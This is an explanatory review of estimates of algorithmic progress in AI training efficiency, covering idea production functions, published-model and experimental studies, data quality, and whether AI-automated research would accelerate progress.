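# Empirical Estimates of Algorithmic Progress and the Returns to AI Research Effort

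## What is being estimated, and the economics behind it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. More training compute generally yields a more capable model, but developers also get more out of each operation than they did a few years ago, because they have better model designs and training methods and choose and prepare their data more carefully. Researchers have tried to measure how fast the required compute falls, using records of published models, controlled training experiments and laboratories' own figures. Some then compare the reduction with the research effort behind it, as economists have done for computer chips, crop yields and whole economies. The comparison bears on whether progress would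 accelerate or slow once AI systems did the research themselves.

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, any fixed recipe for training a model traces a rising curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains algorithmic progress as a leftward shift of that curve. An improved recipe, such as one that filters poor text out of the training data, reaches each level of performance with less compute. The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. If the old recipe needed 10^24 operations to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4.

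A developer can also use the gain to improve performance. With the new recipe, a run of 10^24 operations performs as well as a run of 4 × 10^24 would have with the old one. That larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is its physical training compute multiplied by the cumulative compute efficiency gain since a chosen starting date. "Performance" may mean a benchmark score or pretraining loss, which is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text.

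The word "algorithmic" is slightly imprecise, because better data also shifts the curve. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the shift. A study that leaves data out measures progress in algorithms alone.

The picture also assumes that the old and new curves run parallel. If an innovation makes the curve steeper, its gain grows with the size of the training run, so a figure like "a fourfold gain" has to specify the size. Such innovations make progress harder to measure, because compute budgets grew while training recipes improved.

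Studies report the pace of progress either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for fixed performance falls by half. A halving time of T months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). For language models, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues (2024) is a halving time of eight months, which gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year. A threefold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months, and a tenfold gain to 3.6 months. Modest differences compound quickly, so that over five years a halving time of eight months multiplies efficiency by about 180, and one of twelve months by 32.

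### The idea production function

A rate of progress on its own leaves open what would happen if research effort changed. For that one needs an equation linking effort to progress, which economists call an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting the standard version, which in the notation used here is:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

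A is the level of technology already reached, which for AI training is the cumulative gain in compute efficiency. R is research input, the effort that goes into finding improvements, and can be measured by researchers, spending, papers or the compute used for experiments. The constant θ sets the scale and depends on the units.

The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the input doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait on each other's results. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and a meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues found it to be fairly strong.

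The exponent β measures how past improvements affect the difficulty of later ones. When β is positive, the easy improvements are made first, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given research input can sustain by a factor of 2^β. When β is zero, the hundredth improvement takes as much research input as the first. A negative β would mean that discoveries make later ones easier.

What matters most for the long run is the ratio of the two exponents, and one can get at it without knowing either. Suppose research input and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, g_R and g_A. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Take logarithms of the right side and differentiate with respect to time, and the condition becomes

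λ × g_R − β × g_A = 0, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

This r measures the returns to research effort. On a steady growth path, cumulative research input grows at the same rate as yearly input, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

If AI systems do the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets a fixed stock of hardware do twice as much of it, then research input doubles too, which produces r further doublings of efficiency. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the feedback fades.

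If a field's research input doubles every year and its efficiency doubles every eight months, efficiency doubles 12/8 = 1.5 times for each doubling of research input, so r is 1.5. Both growth rates must be measured in doublings (or logarithms). Dividing the annual percentage increases, 183 percent for efficiency and 100 percent for research input, would give an incorrect value of 1.8. The result also depends heavily on the growth of research input. If research input had tripled each year, which is 1.58 doublings, r would be 0.95 and the forecast would change from acceleration to fading.

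Erdil and colleagues call this division of growth rates the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It holds when growth is steady, which may not be the case in a young field. When research input starts to grow faster, the rate of progress takes time to catch up. With λ at 0.5 and input doubling yearly, the equation implies that roughly two thirds of the gap closes in three years. A ratio taken before progress has caught up understates r. Fitting the whole equation instead requires estimating three unknowns, which takes at least four dated measurements of A even with noiseless data.

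The software data measure both research input and efficiency poorly. A count of researchers leaves out the compute they use for experiments, which may have driven much of the progress. It is also unclear whom to count. For computer chess, one could defend counting only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count starts near zero and so grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Analysts don't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from a model of performance, and the answer can differ by task and by scale. Erdil and colleagues find that often no available measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that about research, but the result means that the form of the equation,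 and much of the confidence in it, has to come from somewhere other than the software data.

### Where the model comes from

It comes from the study of economic growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, firms invest in research, which produces ideas, and the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers. In the notation above, λ is 1 and β is 0. Doubling the number of researchers should therefore permanently double the economy's growth rate.

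Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the prediction of faster growth from more researchers conflicts with the record of the industrialized countries, where the number of researchers had risen a great deal but growth rates had not. His model lets β be positive, so that a growing stock of ideas slows the growth that a given number of researchers can produce. In steady growth, g_A = r × g_R, so technology keeps growing only as long as research input does. A country cannot keep increasing the share of its people who do research forever, so long-run growth in his model depends on things like the rate of population growth. AI researchers would loosen that limit, since developers could increase their number by adding hardware or raising efficiency.

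*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the equation to measure research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The paper calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling held roughly steady, so research productivity fell by the same factor. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year, halving about every 14 years, and for private firms it falls by 8 to 10 percent a year, according to the summary in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025).

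These figures are evidence that β is above zero, but not that r is low. Chip density doubled about 20 times over some four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so the naive ratio puts r for chips near 5. In the whole economy, growth held at around 2 percent a year while research productivity fell at 5 percent, which implies that research input grew at about 5 percent and that r was roughly 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if researchers had been a product of their own technology, progress in chips would have accelerated and growth in the whole economy would have slowed. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't determine r for AI research, which has to be estimated from AI research itself.

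### Whether ideas really get harder to find

The finding has critics, and some of their objections carry over to AI better than others.

A brief comment in *Should-Read*, a series from the Washington economics centre Equitable Growth, questions why steady exponential growth should be the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, the percentage gain shrinks as the total rises, so measured research productivity declines by construction. This objection is fair for national income but weaker for AI efficiency. Doublings are the natural unit for AI efficiency because each one doubles the research that the same hardware can do, whatever the starting level.

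Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that flat productivity growth alongside rising research spending shows ideas are getting scarcer only if growth in ideas turns one-for-one into growth in output. Regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms could also have held output back. They also point out that users of the Jones equation let β differ by period and by industry, which allows the equation to fit any record perfectly.

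They matched US patents to Census records of American private-sector employers from 1977 onwards, then examined the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level among firms in the research surveys, but fell among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies had relied on. Within a given firm, a 10 percent rise in research spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.6 percent more at the end (the elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48). The link from patents to growth also strengthened. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker growing 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. The growth common to all patenting firms, regardless of changes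 in their patent stocks, declined after the early 1990s.

This is good evidence that firms are not getting fewer new ideas per research dollar, but weaker evidence against the Jones equation. The equation concerns the growth *rate* of the stock of ideas, while patents per dollar measure the *flow* of new ones. With λ at 1, new ideas per unit of research equal θ × A^(1−β), which rises with A for any β below 1. The equation therefore predicts rising patents per dollar for, say, β = 0.5. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticities do not guarantee a rising growth rate of patents, but reply that the growth rate of the total patent stock did rise. For β to be zero with λ at 1, however, that growth rate would have had to rise in proportion to research spending, which roughly tripled. Many ideas, surely including AI training methods, are also never patented.

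Their main objection applies to AI in a different form. AI efficiency can be measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't have to be inferred from national income. But measured efficiency can rise for reasons other than new research. Epoch AI notes that if a few scale-dependent innovations raise efficiency more in larger training runs, efficiency climbs because companies bought more chips. An analyst who divides all of that growth by research input credits researchers with gains that came from more hardware, and so overestimates r.

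Ando and colleagues estimate the effect of research on productivity directly, rather than through patents, using over 670,000 yearly observations of US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018. Up to 1991, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research had about 0.1 percent higher productivity the next year, compared with about 0.2 percent after 2008. The increase also appears when they use only the variation in research spending that tax credits predict, to guard against the possibility that firms spend more when they expect good years. On the usual assumption that knowledge loses 15 percent of its value each year, the gross return on an extra dollar of research rose from 8.8 to 23.5 percent.

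They also ask why managers had not noticed and cut back if research productivity were really dropping by 8 to 10 percent a year. But a given percentage improvement is worth more in a larger market, so a firm can sensibly pay more for each one, which weakens the argument.

Their explanation for the higher returns removes much of the conflict with Bloom and colleagues. They rule out interest rates, the cost of research and other causes, and conclude that research now goes out of date faster because rivals' products displace it. Their estimate of the yearly obsolescence rate rises from 12 to 32 percent, with wide error margins, and the return net of obsolescence may not have risen at all. Each firm gains more from its research, partly at its competitors' expense, while the economy as a whole gains little. Returns to a firm differ from returns to a field, so anyone estimating r for AI has to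 specify which one they mean. A laboratory's efficiency may jump because it adopted a competitor's method, and its own research input then explains little of the gain. A laboratory that spends heavily to rediscover what a rival already knows adds to the field's research input without advancing the frontier.

Both groups of critics accept that ideas can run out within a single technology. Ando and colleagues say narrow technical areas can be "fished out", citing the slowing growth in transistors per chip. Fort and colleagues see a burst of breakthrough patents around the personal computer and the internet, followed by a levelling off as those fields matured. Training large neural networks efficiently is a narrow technical area by the standards of either study, so a positive β remains the sensible starting assumption. A β estimated during a burst may also be too low for the years after.

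## Estimates from published models

Few researchers can afford to repeat large training runs, so most estimates of algorithmic progress use records of published models. For each model, an analyst needs the release date, a measure of performance and the amount of training compute.

The threshold method takes the models that reach a fixed level of performance and keeps only those that needed less training compute than every earlier one. The rate of algorithmic progress is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release date.

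The scaling-law method fits one equation to all the models. The equation predicts performance from compute, or from model size and data, with an added term for the date. If a 2022 model outperforms a 2019 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the date term accounts for the difference. Dividing that term by the effect of compute gives the equivalent reduction in compute. This method uses every model, but the estimate can be wrong if the equation has the wrong form.

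### Image classifiers

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied the threshold method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The threshold was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. A network met it if its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of most of the networks themselves. To calculate the training computation each network needed to match AlexNet, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes required.

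By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which gives a halving time of 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper over the same years.

Small training choices substantially changed the estimate. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing its final accuracy. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the total efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

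They nevertheless thought the 44-fold estimate was too low. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no system had reached before, and the threshold method does not count that advance because nobody knows how much compute an older design would have needed to match it. Progress was also faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the estimated halving time depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. It is 7.7 months if the network's top guess must be right for 60 percent of images (about AlexNet's level), 5.4 months at 84 percent, and about 20 days at 88 percent. Newer designs save little compute at an easy threshold because an old design can reach it with slightly more. An old design may never reach a hard threshold, and then the saving has no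 upper limit.

They therefore used the scaling-law method, building on a dataset of 124 image classifiers and taking at most three models from each paper. Their equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = c₀ + c₁ × (year − 2012) + c₂ × log(compute)

D = d₀ + d₁ × (year − 2012) + d₂ × log(number of training images)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Progress can raise C, through better use of compute, or D, through better use of data. The estimate of d₁ was too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all the detected progress was in the use of compute.

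A year of progress adds c₁ to C, and halving the compute subtracts c₂ × ln 2, so progress offsets the halving after ln 2 × c₂/c₁ years. With their values of 0.159 for c₁ and 0.154 for c₂, this halving time is about eight months. When they refitted the equation to random resamples of the dataset, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the improvement in accuracy among algorithms, compute and the amount of data. The equation is not linear, so each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change. They therefore averaged over every possible order, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much larger and more recent network, algorithms and compute each accounted for 44 percent of the improvement and data for 12 percent. The share of algorithms ranged from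 71 percent between AlexNet and another early network to 25 percent between two later ones, as one would expect if compute budgets grew faster than algorithms improved.

### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the scaling-law method to text. They gathered records from 2012 to 2023 on over 400 models, using about 200 papers and their own tests. About 230 of the models had all the information they needed. Each model had a loss score on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) or Penn Treebank (an older standard collection of English text).

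Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + G/N^p + H/D^q

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and G, H, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues let the other two terms shrink with time:

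L = E + (G/N^p) × e^(−u(Y − Y₀)) + (H/D^q) × e^(−v(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. A year of progress reduces the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(u/p) and the data by e^(v/q). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two factors multiply, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (u/p + v/q) years.

In the final version of the paper, u is −0.001, p is 0.083, v is 0.038 and q is 0.030. The sum in brackets is about 1.25, which means a 3.5-fold gain each year and a halving time of 6.6 months. The median over resampled datasets is 6.1 months. Taken literally, these values attribute all the progress to the use of data, but this split is much less certain than the combined rate, because when resampling raises u it tends to lower v. The equation also can't separate better data from better use of the same data.

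Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. Variants in which the exponents p and q change over time did about as well as the team's preferred one. The records therefore don't show whether progress shifts the scaling curve or makes it steeper.

The main estimate of the halving time is about eight months in both versions of the paper, but the interval widened. The March 2024 preprint gave 5 to 14 months at 95 percent confidence. Later that year, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues gave 2 to 22 months at 90 percent confidence. A lower confidence level should narrow an interval, so something else must have widened it.

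Part of the change came from rechecking the records and correcting errors, which moved the median of the preferred equation from 8.4 to 6.1 months and its 95 percent interval from 4.5–14.3 to 2.4–14.8 months. A larger part came from how the team calculated the headline interval. The preprint used only the preferred equation, while the later version pools estimates from equations with different structures, so its interval includes uncertainty about which equation is right. At 95 percent confidence, the pooled interval would be 0.9 to 24.6 months, or a 1.4-fold to 10,000-fold gain per year, though the team distrusts the fast end of that range.

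That range does not reflect every choice of method. The main analysis measures D by the size of the dataset. If D instead counts every token processed in training, including repeats, the median halving time drops to 3.0 months. A threshold check on a few models from 2019 onwards gives longer halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for two levels of performance.

Compute still contributed more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues use the Shapley method to attribute 60 to 95 percent of performance gains to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithmic progress. They also make a rougher comparison of the sources of growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold and efficiency 22,000-fold, so physical compute accounted for 58 percent of the growth on a log scale. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the dataset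 shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

The final version of the paper separately estimates the effect of one innovation, the transformer, which is the 2017 network design that nearly all later language models use. The estimate is a 9.6-fold gain in compute efficiency, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is almost two years of progress at the average rate.

### Newer estimates

The loss scores in that dataset end in 2023, and developers now judge models mainly by benchmarks, which new models tend to max out within a year or two. To deal with this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores. They could then compare models that nobody had tested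 on the same benchmark.

Their main method assumes that capability = k × log(compute) + s, where s is the quality of the training recipe. They isolated the effect of compute by estimating k within three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that each family shares one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, s rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

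The estimated yearly gain is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a 4-fold gain, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Using all models at once lowers the gain to 2.7-fold, but this estimate is biased because newer models have both more compute and better recipes, so it attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better recipes. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and date together has trouble separating them for the same reason, but it gives a 20-fold gain.

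Aaron Scher applied the threshold method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher combined estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, and drew a line for each capability level. The median slope implies a 16-fold gain per year, while a weighted mean from the same data, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gives 60-fold.

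"Catch-up" in the title refers to how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This can be faster than progress at the frontier. For instance, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the larger model's compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Within two model families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at a similar slope in both. They attributed the part of the historical rise that compute growth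 did not explain to algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 3.5-fold a year. The slope was slightly lower for the largest models, and they inferred one family's time horizons from other benchmarks.

| Study | Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law with a date term | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Slope within model families | 6 | 1 to 50 across families |
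| Same | Threshold | about 10 | 2 to 400 across capability levels |
| Same | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| MIRI (2025) | Threshold, median slope | 16 | not given |
| Same | Threshold, weighted mean | 60 | not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | METR time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%, as listed by Epoch AI) |

### How far to trust the rates

The highest figures mostly come from the threshold method, which relies on very few models. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line whenever three models at a capability level had set new records for low compute. Two models released close together can therefore produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. If that rate held for a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.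 Medians protect against the worst cases, but they don't correct for another problem. As the number of models grows, the lowest compute among them tends to fall even if the typical recipe doesn't improve, because there are more chances of an extreme value.

Many developers no longer disclose training compute, so analysts have to estimate it, often from guesses about the hardware and how long it ran. If they underestimate a model's compute, the model can wrongly appear to set a record for compute efficiency.

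The records also contain little information about post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers have put a great deal of effort into it since 2024, but too little data on its compute is public to fit a trend. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho and colleagues deliberately left post-training out of their 2024 study, and the newer studies capture it only partly.

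Developers may also tune models to benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that major developers report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by less than three months' worth of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but a developer who trains hard on one set of mathematics problems probably improves on the others too, and the comparison would not detect that.

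Parker Whitfill has raised a more basic objection to the 2024 study, reported by its lead author, Anson Ho, in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. The study's equation makes progress depend only on the date, so it treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, the fit attributes some of the software's effect to compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If laboratories with little compute compensate with better software, the estimate is too high. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

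Slopes estimated within a model family, as in the 2025 paper and the time-horizon study, largely avoid this problem because one laboratory trained the whole family. They give yearly gains of about 3.5 to 6. These estimates come from only a handful of families, however, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

Ho's overall judgement in the newsletter is a gain of about 10-fold a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, or halving times of about 2 to 12 months. One reason he gives for believing the rate is fast is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 took about as much training compute as GPT-3 of 2020 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

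The lower half of Ho's range is better supported than the upper half. The within-family slopes and the GPT-3 comparison fall in the lower half, while most of the support for rates above 10 comes from threshold lines and from a regression that separates the effects of compute and date poorly. Post-training could still justify a higher figure, but nobody has measured its contribution well. None of these studies can show how much of the gain came from better data or from innovations that help more in larger training runs.

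### Falling prices

The price of using AI at a given level of performance has also dropped quickly, but this is a different trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the fall at about 13-fold a year. Prices for individual tasks can fall even faster. The price of answering a PhD-level science question at 75 percent accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

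These are costs of running a model, not of training it. They can fall without any change in algorithms, because chips get cheaper or competition cuts profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at openly available models and dividing out the decline in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. If a developer trains a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run, the price falls while the training compute used to reach that level of performance rises.

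## Evidence from training experiments and laboratories' own records

Published models differ in design, data and compute all at once, but an experiment can separate the effects of each. Researchers train an old design and a new one on the same text and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because the data are the same, the ratio of the two amounts measures only the difference in algorithms. Training is expensive, so these experiments are small.

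### Retraining the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023. They took a tiny modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

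Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it 1.44-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 percent. Moving a normalization step earlier in each layer and replacing plain gradient descent with a newer optimizer produced the largest gains, 1.87-fold each.

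The savings also don't multiply. When the team reversed four innovations together, efficiency differed by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.43 predicted by multiplying their separately measured effects. The team compares reversing one innovation alone to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Multiplying the gains reported in individual papers therefore overstates total progress. The overstatement is larger still because papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains for it than later comparisons do.

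All the tested innovations together, including the switch to the transformer, gave about an 8-fold gain at this scale. The team then included estimates from other papers for better datasets (3-fold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2-fold). These brought the total to 76-fold and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

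### Gains that grow with the training run

The team's second set of experiments accounts for much of the missing factor. They trained transformers and LSTMs, which were the standard language models before transformers, at a range of sizes. In the first version of the paper, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A later revision changed the 6.3 to 7.9.

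The gain grows because the transformer's scaling curve is steeper. Suppose the old design's loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new design's in proportion to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the old design would need gives

gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

Between the two measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so the exponent b/a − 1 is about 0.42. Extrapolating with that exponent to 10^23 operations gives a gain of roughly 14,000. Epoch AI extended the paper's fitted curve instead and got more than 20,000.

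The revised paper uses a smaller budget, 1.3 × 10^22 operations, to represent 2023. At that budget, switching from the LSTM to the early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. Switching from a 2020 scaling law to the Chinchilla law gives a further 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale, because the earlier law had led developers to train large models on too little data. Everything else the team counted gives a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a log scale. The remaining 6.5-fold gap to the estimate of Ho and colleagues could come from better data, error in the exponents or many small innovations that nobody tested.

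On this account, developers of small models saw much less progress. At 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law. Gundlach later found a similarly modest rate of about 1.6-fold a year in a public contest to train a small model quickly, with the data and model size held fixed.

The measured rate also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. If a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and invented nothing, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would still grow by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's steeper scaling curve gives it a larger advantage in larger runs. Its efficiency would stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline would be zero.

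The figure for 10^23 operations relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 10^18 operations, five orders of magnitude fewer, and the largest LSTM used under 10^17, at least six orders fewer. With an exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.42, the gain at 10^23 would be about 5,000, and with 0.5 it would be about 47,000. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has put the same work into LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite one study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers and another, on machine translation, that found little difference between designs. The evidence that some innovations gain with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure for 10^23.

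### Better data as the rival explanation

None of these experiments varied the training data. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At his preferred estimate of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the designs don't look that different. Ho thinks most of the gain came from data, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and aim it at the tasks they care about. They also pay a great deal for data. One supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

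Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can reduce training compute by an especially large factor. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, a roughly 30-fold gain if the compute used to train the teacher is excluded. Distillation does little for a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger model to learn from, so it explains rapid catching up better than new capabilities.

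Direct measurements of data quality show smaller gains. The creators of one filtered dataset reported a 10-fold improvement in efficiency, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. Either figure would account for much or all of their 6.5-fold gap, though neither is close to a million-fold. These tests may miss some of the benefit. Steven Byrnes points out that a model's skill at predicting or completing text can differ a lot from its score on a particular benchmark, and a developer who buys thousands of worked mathematics problems is trying to raise the benchmark score. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

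Ho observes that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependent innovations can't explain this, because they deliver their extra gains only as training runs grow. The improvement must have had another cause, and data is a possible one.

More recent evidence points the same way. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes post-training. But a commenter there suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. McCandlish also gave only an upper limit, and calculating a yearly rate would require figures for each model.

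The two explanations can both be true, and better data may itself make the scaling curve steeper.

### What this does to the returns to research

Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are too high if part of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in runs of 10^25 operations. A company discovers it while its runs are small, then scales up a thousandfold and records a 4-fold gain. If AI systems took over research while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, the same discovery would bring only the 1.1-fold gain.

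Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from the 2025 recipe's scaling curve that this recipe would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

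To remove the effect of extra compute, the company should instead train the 2026 recipe with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The correction is modest because the company compares each recipe with the previous year's, which was already a transformer. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM therefore does not affect the comparison.

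Even a modest correction could matter. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. An r of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, still above the threshold for acceleration, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is below it. The size of the correction is unknown, since Davidson made up the numbers and is guessing at how companies measure efficiency. He asks companies to publish the fixed-compute comparison. His reply is less reassuring for estimates of r that use a long record of published models, over which compute budgets grew enormously.

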